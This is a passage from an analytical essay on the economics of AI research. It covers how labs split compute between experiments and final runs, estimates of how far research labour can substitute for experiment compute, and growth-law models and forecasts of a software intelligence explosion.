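Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, which disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs made up about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, compared with just under 10% at OpenAI. Chips tend to do less useful work per hour in experiments than in final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

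A developer can also use more compute for research while using less for its final training runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025.

These budgets look large next to the example with 400 ideas, in which the experiments cost 22% as much as the final run. OpenAI's other R&D compute in 2024 cost about nine times as much as its final runs, enough for about 40 such programmes of experiments. Part of the difference comes from synthetic data, unreleased models and chips running below full speed. The rest may come from laboratories running many more large tests than the example allows, which would explain why the search for discoveries is expensive even though a single published discovery can be cheap.

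Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, gives figures for the week of 13 to 20 July. Besides the 12% of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6%, EconoTimes reports. The 6% doesn't measure safety's share of effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, a caution from Anthropic that the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) relays in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

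You's figure of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter comes to about $750 million a week. If roughly two thirds went to R&D, in line with what Downing reports for the first half of the year, Anthropic spent around $500 million a week on R&D compute. At the percentages above, AI-driven research would have used about $60 million of that and safety work about $30 million. A training run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $225 million at the H800 rates, so a week of R&D compute would have paid for two.

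The companies devote a large share of their compute to experiments and other development work, though they could use those chips to serve more customers or make their final training runs bigger. Their managers, who can see the results and have better information than any outsider, evidently think the extra research is worth billions of dollars. This supports the view that compute is an important input to finding better algorithms.

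But the share of R&D compute used for work other than final runs doesn't show how many discoveries that compute produces, or how many a company would still make with half the chips. The share is also above half at MiniMax and Z.ai, whose budgets are 23 to 35 times smaller than OpenAI's, so we can't use it to infer the minimum compute that research requires. It also combines the search for new methods with generating data and training unreleased models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the purpose of every workload so that outsiders can verify a slowdown. Such logs could also help researchers estimate how much compute it takes to discover a better algorithm.

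A recent experiment shows that access to chips doesn't guarantee a discovery. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human researchers' improvement. They may have lacked good ideas, or they may have needed a larger budget, since several of the 2024 innovations in Barnett's catalogue used hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of compute at the H800 rates.

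## Whether research labour can stand in for experiment compute

AI workers could soon give a company far more research labour, while its supply of chips grows more slowly. How much the extra labour speeds up research depends on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### A formula for research output

Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Most of the debate about AI research uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

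Y = (a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace at which algorithms improve, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. All three are measured relative to today, so they currently equal 1. The weight a describes how much compute matters at the moment. If a = 0.5, 1% more compute speeds up progress by about 0.5%, and so does 1% more labour. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution:

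σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

When σ is below 1 (ρ is negative), the inputs are complements. Extra labour then helps less and less, and progress can't exceed a ceiling of a^(1/ρ) unless the company gets more compute. At σ = 0 labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so extra labour alone achieves nothing. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and there is no ceiling. In between, at σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function:

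Y = K^a · L^(1 − a)

This has no ceiling either, but each doubling of labour multiplies progress by less than two. Cotra's square-root rule is the case with a = 0.5.

The table shows the pace of progress when labour increases and compute stays fixed, with a = 0.5.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
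| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

Whether σ is 0.83 or 1 hardly matters for a tenfold increase in labour, but it changes the rate of progress by a factor of three for a thousandfold increase. At σ = 0.83, the rate also approaches its ceiling slowly, and even a million times the labour would make progress only about 24 times as fast.

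The ceiling also depends heavily on a. At σ = 0.83 it is about 410 if a is 0.3, but only 6 if a is 0.7. A company that spends its research budget efficiently spends a fraction a of it on compute, so a can be roughly estimated from the company's accounts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the same split holds for research, a is about two thirds and the ceiling is about 8.

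In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 Redwood Research post about an Anthropic model, Ryan Greenblatt uses a version of the Cobb-Douglas function to estimate how fast algorithms improve. The exponent is 0.55 for labour, meaning how fast a company's employees work, and 0.45 for compute. If everyone worked four times as fast with the same compute, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make progress 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast. The formula is meant for changes of less than about 30-fold, and it doesn't apply to hiring four times as many people, which helps much less than making everyone four times as fast.

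Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so a fourfold speed-up of labour makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress would take a 5.3-fold speed-up, or 3.7-fold or 21-fold with the other two exponents. Anthropic's statement implies that labour matters even less. It reported a productivity gain of about fourfold from Mythos and wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40-fold. If "productivity" means working speed, which Anthropic didn't make clear, these figures imply a labour exponent of about 0.25.

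Some forecasts leave out either research labour or experiment compute, so they don't address whether one can stand in for the other. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast of task lengths that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, partly because this keeps the model simple. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) instead counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, and acknowledges that the model therefore can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an acceleration.

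### Estimates from factories and AI companies

Until 2025 the best-known estimates of σ came from outside AI. Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States at 0.5 to 0.7, as *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes. Epoch AI's researchers argued that if AI research had an elasticity of 0.7, a software-only acceleration would soon fade. With a = 0.5 as well, progress could never get much faster than five times today's rate. But the 0.7 figure comes from manufacturing, where workers and machines do very different things from researchers and chips.

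Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of how far labour can stand in for experiment compute in AI research. They collected data through 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). Their regressions use 27 yearly observations, although these date ranges cover only 25 company-years.

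They infer σ from how companies respond to prices. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants to do, then

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers. At σ = 0.5, the company uses 3.2 times as much compute per researcher, so its compute bill shrinks relative to its wage bill. At σ = 2 it uses 100 times as much, and its compute bill grows tenfold relative to wages. If companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, that suggests compute and labour are substitutes.

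Companies publish few of the necessary numbers. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They calculated wages from the accounts of DeepMind and the early OpenAI where they could, and filled the gaps with job postings and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rate for the chips each company probably had. Their research compute figures are the weakest, because they rely on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year.

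The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Taken literally, with a = 0.5, it implies that a thousand times the labour would make progress 330 times as fast, and that a company with no experiment compute would still progress at a third of today's pace. The second result is hard to believe, so even if the estimate describes the past decade well, the formula probably fails when compute is very scarce.

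The alternative model measures research compute by how many experiments it allows at close to the size of the largest training runs. 1e23 FLOP is enough for 100 runs of 1e21 FLOP, but only a hundredth of a run of 1e25 FLOP. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide research compute by training compute. They also allow for researchers' ability to extrapolate from smaller runs, but this doesn't affect σ if that ability stays constant. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 after allowing for data errors. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

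An invented example shows how one company's purchases can support both conclusions. Over some period, wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, the largest training runs grow a thousandfold, and the company's research compute per employee grows 400-fold. If compute is measured in FLOP, the company buys 400 times as much at a tenth of the price, which implies that σ is ln 400 / ln 10, or 2.6. But a frontier-sized experiment now takes a thousand times as much compute, so its price has risen a hundredfold. The company can run 0.4 times as many of these experiments per employee as before, a small reduction for such a large price rise, which implies that σ is only about 0.2.

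So the estimate depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models to stay useful. The scaling curves in the previous section suggest that researchers can learn a lot from small runs. But some methods only work at scale, and companies pay for large tests, so raw compute is probably not quite the right measure either.

The data can't settle this, because the fixed ratio makes the number of frontier experiments the same in every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but this is weak evidence for the estimate because the same training compute figures appear on both sides of the equation. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, only the constant would change, but the error would matter if companies had changed how they divide their chips between research and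 training.

| Version of the estimate | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to predict the price ratio | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The last row addresses the possibility that something else, such as researchers becoming more productive, raised both wages and the use of compute. The contrast between the columns holds under all these changes, but the first column's estimate depends on how prices are calculated. A different method brings it below 1, where labour and compute are complements.

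Whitfill and Wu see a case for each model. The raw-compute model relies on better data. But if it were correct, the estimate shouldn't change when training compute is added to the regression, and it changes completely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-wrote a year later, calls the findings inconclusive.

### The case against a hard ceiling

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates of ρ overstate how tightly compute limits progress. The estimates run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times fairly implausible. With unlimited brilliant researchers, a company could find better ideas, stop failing runs early and optimise every part of its software.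 It could also test ideas in smaller models, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1.

The researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 were less optimistic. They guessed that 900 times the labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, which fits a σ between about 0.5 and 0.93 if a is 0.5. The comparison is rough because they were told to assume that the chip supply would keep growing.

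Davidson also doubts that the formula holds for such large changes. Many of the studies behind it saw the ratio of labour to capital vary only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. This is a good reason to distrust both a ceiling calculated from factory data and the Cobb-Douglas function, which nobody has tested over that range either.

In the long run, economies seem to behave as if σ were close to 1. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because businesses eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory with twice the workers and the same machines is crowded at first, but then its managers reorganise the work. Davidson thinks fast AI workers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That assumes they can find better methods without much trial and error on the same scarce chips.

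Standard estimates also cover only the number of workers, but AI models are getting smarter and faster too. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. If they are right, improving the quality of labour might help a lot even where adding people wouldn't.

Better algorithms can also ease the shortage of experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. So K can grow even when the number of chips stays fixed. A sceptic can answer that companies use the same gains to train stronger models, and that experiments on last year's models won't show how to improve next year's.

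Davidson replies that, by this argument, algorithmic progress should already have slowed, and it hasn't. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments those chips could run has fallen over the past decade. One commenter objected that each company may still have run as many as before by raising its budget. For example, it could have spent half its training compute on 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size, whether a full-size model cost $1 million or $100 million. Davidson thinks companies' training runs outgrew their total compute too, but isn't confident. If so, the growing number of researchers may have made up for the drop in experiments, which would mean that labour had substituted for compute.

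The CES formula also treats labour and compute as the inputs to a single process, but a company short of chips can switch to research that needs little compute, such as work on scaffolding or training data. The ceiling then matters only if every promising line of research needs a lot of compute.

In the discussion under the LessWrong version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Greenblatt argued from history that σ is not well below 1. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by only three or four. If σ were well below 1, labour should have become the hard limit long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but they are not.

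Whitfill answered that quantities alone show little, because compute also became far cheaper relative to labour, and a company would buy more of the cheaper input even if the two were complements. Davidson largely accepted Greenblatt's argument for raw compute but thought it weaker for near-frontier experiments, whose number had changed much less. Davidson guessed that labour had grown about tenfold after adjusting for duplicated work and declining quality. At ρ = −0.4, 1% more labour would then still add about 0.28% to the pace of progress, down from 0.5% before. So the history rules out a low σ only if raw compute is the right measure of experiments.

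Time could also limit progress. If each experiment takes two weeks and researchers need its result to design the next one, they can complete only 26 rounds a year, however many chips or colleagues they have. Davidson raised this possibility in the same discussion but doubted that it sets a low limit, because other sciences have continued to benefit from more research effort.

Despite making these arguments, Davidson didn't consider an explosion likely. The Forethought note gives a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

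### A company with slower researchers

It is hard to imagine what millions of superhuman researchers would achieve, but easier to imagine a company with worse researchers than today's. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three companies that use the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
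| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above the median of a leading AI company | Same as a leading AI company | Everyone world-class |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

The different working times represent differences in how fast the staff think. AutomatedCorp stands for a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each 50 times as fast as a person. The comparison leaves aside practical problems such as fitting a year's computing into a week.

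Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of the time or less. If slower and weaker staff would hold a company back that much, faster and better staff should help about as much, and anyone who expects a large slowdown but only a small speedup has to explain the difference. Greenblatt expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times as fast.

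The CES formula can produce that difference. With a = 0.5 and σ = 0.71, a hundredfold cut in labour makes progress 26 times slower, while a hundredfold increase makes it only 3.9 times faster. At σ = 1 the factor is 10 in both directions. So one can agree that SlowCorp would struggle without expecting a large speed-up at AutomatedCorp. But the thought experiment raises the question of why returns to labour should fall off just above the level of today's researchers.

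Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who have the same chips as people but think 50 times more slowly. Human researchers show that these aliens would be wrong to assume that faster thinking would hardly help them, and humans may be wrong to assume the same about themselves.

Davidson had already answered a similar example in the LessWrong discussion. If labour and near-frontier experiments were strong complements, the aliens would know that they were short of labour. They would have more chips than they had time to write experiments for, and wouldn't ask for more chips. Human researchers do ask for more compute, and companies also pay very high salaries, so both inputs seem valuable today. But Davidson suspected that even the aliens could use extra chips, for example to search automatically through many network designs. On that view, the example is probably the best argument against strong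 complementarity.

Companies may have chosen to be near the balance point, since they can shift money between chips and staff until neither is much scarcer than the other. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat. A farm with the right amount of water loses most of its crop if the water is cut a hundredfold, but gains little from a hundred times as much. They doubt the comparison fits AI, partly because research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet without becoming useless, though this is again an argument about raw compute. Their stronger reason is that companies can't hire employees who think 50 times as fast, whatever they pay, so their budgets don't show what such employees would be worth.

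Some features of the example exaggerate the likely speed-up. A week is a short time to start and finish a project. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, who may matter most, while AutomatedCorp only gains more people of the same quality. Greenblatt and Lifland do allow for crowding, by making SlowCorp's workforce five times smaller but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger.

### How to measure σ

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes an experiment in which companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. This would be expensive, though companies could reduce the cost by varying AI labour instead of human labour. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

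The survey would measure a better than σ. With a = 0.5, doubling labour makes progress 1.33 times as fast at σ = 0.5, 1.40 times at σ = 0.83 and 1.41 times at σ = 1. No manager can judge the pace of research precisely enough to tell these apart. To measure σ, a company has to change the ratio of labour to compute by much more than a factor of two.

Cutting a team's compute is the cheapest way to test what happens when labour is plentiful relative to compute. In the formula, a team with a hundredth of its usual compute has the same ratio of labour to compute as one with a hundred times its usual labour. A company could randomly assign teams either a full compute budget or a hundredth of one, and give half the teams in each group ten times as much help from AI workers. After a few months, it would test each team's best method in large runs and calculate the compute-equivalent gain.

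| σ | Effect of ten times the labour with full compute | Effect with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4 times the progress | 1.2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

The difference between the two columns is much easier to detect than the difference between 1.40 and 1.41. But the help from AI workers would have to equal ten times the team's existing labour, and companies don't yet agree on how to measure that.

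The experiment should also test whether experiments must be large to be useful, since that assumption reversed Whitfill and Wu's result. Two groups of teams could receive the same total compute, with one group limited to small runs. If both groups' methods worked equally well in the final tests, total compute would be the better measure. If the methods from small runs kept failing at full size, the number of near-frontier experiments would matter more.

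The results would still be noisy, because one lucky idea can outweigh months of ordinary progress and teams at the same company hear about one another's discoveries. A trial lasting a few months might also make compute look more essential than it is, because teams used to plentiful chips would need time to learn to work with fewer. Jones uses that kind of adjustment to explain why σ is higher in the long run.

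## The feedback loop when models help to build their successors

Until recently, a company could get more research labour only by hiring people. Once AI models can do research, it can also run copies of them on its chips. Better algorithms then increase the supply of research labour, which the company can use to look for still better algorithms.

Better algorithms add research labour in two ways. They make the next model more capable, so each copy does better research, and they reduce the compute needed to run a copy, so the same chips can run more copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) compares this to an older loop in which better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better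 at designing machines. Researchers now use the term "software intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that sustains itself without extra chips or staff.

The loop also changes how much extra chips speed up research. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's square-root rule. While people do the research, doubling the chips makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because the number of researchers stays the same. Once AI does all the research, chips run the researchers as well as the experiments, so doubling the chips doubles both and makes progress twice as fast. The company still has to divide its chips between the two, and in this example an even split works best.

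### A growth law for algorithmic efficiency

Most models of the loop adapt a formula for the growth of ideas that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For algorithmic efficiency A, it is

(dA/dt) / A = k · S^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. S is research input, which can include labour and experiment compute, and k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the input. The exponent β describes how much harder progress gets as efficiency rises. Tadepalli cites removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data as examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up.

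If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, the right side has to stay constant. That requires λ times the growth rate of S to equal β times the growth rate of A, so

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of S)

This ratio is the returns to research. If r is 2, each doubling of cumulative research input doubles efficiency twice.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The amount of AI labour is the number of chips times the efficiency with which they run researchers, so S grows in proportion to A, and the law becomes

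(dA/dt) / A = k′ · A^(λ−β)

where k′ absorbs the fixed hardware. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and every gain in efficiency makes the next one come faster. If β is larger, r is below 1 and progress slows down.

The reason is easiest to see when λ = 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work. At r = 2, twice as many workers have 1.41 times as much work to do, so the next doubling takes 71% as long. At r = 0.8, they have 2.4 times as much work, so it takes 19% longer. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes six months.

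| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 38 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 | 8.5 | 12 | 29 | 148 months |

Ten doublings make training about a thousand times as efficient. A lower λ makes both speed-ups and slowdowns more gradual. At λ = 0.5 and r = 2, ten doublings take 31 months instead of 20.

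In the r = 2 row, the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20.5 months, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. People who use these models mean that the curve could fit well over a large range before something else limits growth.

The threshold is 1 only if research input grows in proportion to AI labour. If experiments matter as much as labour and the number of experiments stays fixed, S grows only as the square root of A, and the threshold for r rises to 2. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping and the acceleration ends, whatever the value of r.

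Adding hardware speeds up the loop but doesn't change this threshold. The forum post *More compute -> people run more experiments -> higher chance to discover better algorithms* explains that exponential growth in chips, multiplied by exponential growth in efficiency, is still exponential. Under the growth law with full automation, if the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and r is 0.5, efficiency also ends up growing 2.5-fold a year. If r is 0.8, it ends up growing about 39-fold a year, again assuming that experiments don't hold research back. A value of r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but not very rapid progress while companies keep buying chips.

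### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research input. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural logarithms). Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year (0.86) since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07, so doubling research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

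Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates, some from other branches of AI, by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | Basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
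| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the ranges for r include 1, so they allow both an explosion and a loop that dies out. The disagreement comes mainly from the measurements of algorithmic efficiency. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, efficiency gains of twofold a year give an r of 0.8, threefold gives 1.3, and tenfold gives 2.7. Epoch AI notes that some of the published values assume threefold progress, while its own best guess is now tenfold. That change alone would roughly double r. But progress may have been slower before developers put so much effort into reinforcement learning, in which case the tenfold rate doesn't apply to earlier years.

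Using staff numbers as the only research input may also overstate r. If experiment compute grew fourfold a year and mattered as much as labour, total research input grew 3.1-fold a year, and Tadepalli's efficiency figure gives an r of 0.82 instead of 1.07. The same assumption raises the threshold for an explosion on fixed hardware from 1 to 2, so an estimate that looks just high enough can fall well short once experiment compute is included.

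### Forecasts of speed and size

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guessed that such a loop had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same time.

The newsletter author at Epoch AI is more doubtful, giving roughly a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software gain in a year. Davidson's 2025 range for a gain of that size was 10 to 40%, which includes the newsletter author's estimate. Such a gain equals about ten years of ordinary progress if the past rate was threefold a year, but only five if it was tenfold.

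The size of an intelligence explosion also depends on how far algorithms can improve before they near a limit. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman questions an estimate of that limit based on the Chinchilla scaling law. Taken to its extreme, the law implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. It's hard to be confident in the formula that far outside its tested range.

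A larger loop could include the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several sectors whose research helps one another. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Growth explodes if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Hardware and the economy can grow in this model, unlike in the situation Davidson and Houlden studied, so a software loop that would fade on fixed hardware might keep accelerating.

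### Gains measured while training runs were growing

All these estimates of r rely on past efficiency gains, which developers made while their training runs were getting larger. Some of the methods they adopted help more in larger runs, so part of the measured progress came from adding chips. A company with fixed hardware wouldn't get that part.

In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture-of-experts models are hardly better than dense ones in small training runs but four times as efficient in large ones. If developers scale up after discovering the method and an analyst credits the full fourfold gain to research, the estimate of r will be too high. During a software intelligence explosion, the company's training compute would stay roughly the same, so it would get only the smaller gain.

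The MIT results suggest that this could matter a lot for estimates covering many years. By Forethought's figures, holding training runs at 1e18 FLOP would have roughly halved the growth rate of efficiency. Halving the table's highest central estimate, 1.89, would bring it just below 1. This correction is rough because it relies on tiny models and a comparison with LSTMs.

Davidson accepts the objection but thinks it has little effect on the figures that companies probably use internally. In the earlier example, a company uses 1e25 FLOP for its 2025 model and 3e25 for its 2026 model, and the newer method looks about three times as efficient. To remove the benefit of the larger run, the company can use the 2026 method to train a model with only 1e25 FLOP, then estimate how much compute the old method would need to match it. If the old method would need 2.5e25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold. The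 correction is small because the company compares successive models, which differ by one year's growth in compute instead of a decade's.

Davidson chose those numbers to illustrate the calculation, so they aren't evidence that the real correction is small. The scaling experiments discussed earlier suggest how large it could be. If a new method improved on the old one as transformers improved on LSTMs, tripling the training compute would raise the measured gain by about 53%. With the newer transformer design from Chen and colleagues, it would raise the gain by only about 4%. Davidson's example of 20% falls between the two. Recent refinements are probably more like the second case than the first, which supports the reply.

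Even a small correction can matter when r is close to 1. Because r depends on growth rates, replacing a threefold yearly gain with a 2.5-fold one reduces r by about 17%, for example from 1.2 to 1.0. The reply is also a weak defence of the published estimates, many of which use public data from long periods in which compute grew enormously.

A company on fixed hardware could still make its training runs somewhat larger by moving chips from other research. Final training runs took just under a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so moving chips could have allowed a run several times as large. But a company can do this only once or twice before it takes the chips it needs for experiments and for running AI researchers.

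Epoch AI considers two other ways around the problem of scale. AI researchers might find methods that work much better without larger runs, but the author suspects this is hard, since otherwise people would already have found them. Better training data may be more promising, because companies can build new reinforcement learning tasks without enlarging the final run. Nobody knows how much this would help, and some data improvements may also depend on scale. Given both the faster measured progress and the problem of scale, the author now thinks an explosion is less likely, but still possible.

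Companies could narrow this disagreement by publishing the comparison that Davidson proposes. Each year, a company would train its new method at both the old and new amounts of compute, then use the old method's scaling curve to calculate the gain at each amount. Since the company would train the full-size model anyway, the only extra run would be the one at the old amount of compute, which in the example would cost about $22 million at the H800 rates used earlier. A series of smaller runs would cost much less, but the company would then have to extrapolate. Several years of figures would show whether gains at fixed compute are keeping up with gains at the frontier.

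To estimate r, outsiders would also need to know how much human labour, AI labour and experiment compute went into those gains. Forethought argues in the podcast that companies should publish such data, because most of it is now internal. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for experiments as the best source of further evidence. Epoch AI suggests repeating the tests of individual algorithms at larger scales, measuring progress after pretraining, and studying how software progress changes when researchers are short of compute.

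### More AI workers and more capable ones

The growth law treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this is implausible in AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform, with people doing the rest. The tasks are complements, so doing much more of one makes up only partly for doing too little of another.

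Suppose AI can do half of the research tasks at almost no cost, so human researchers can concentrate on the other half. With the model's baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, total research output rises to at most six times what the people could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370 times. More efficient AI brings output closer to the maximum, but the maximum itself rises only if AI can do more of the tasks.

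Capability also has limited value without efficiency. Imagine a company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more. Even if its AI can perform every task, the company has the labour of at most 2,000 people. Being able to do more kinds of task spreads the same AI labour more thinly. A lasting acceleration therefore needs both improvements, and Tadepalli gives each its own version of r:

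Efficiency returns = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research input)

Capability returns = (rate at which the human-only share shrinks) / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research input)

Here σ measures how easily research tasks can substitute for one another. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, and the smaller of the two eventually determines the pace. The second condition is easier to meet when tasks can substitute for one another, because the remaining human work is less of an obstacle.

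The efficiency returns are the 1.07 from the table of estimates. Nobody outside the companies has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute, which wouldn't be available if hardware were fixed.

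The model needs an estimate of how much work lies in long tasks to convert longer horizons into a larger automated share of research. Human completion times for 96 METR tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, so doubling research input would raise the ceiling on research output about 11-fold, though output would reach that ceiling only with enough AI labour.

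Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

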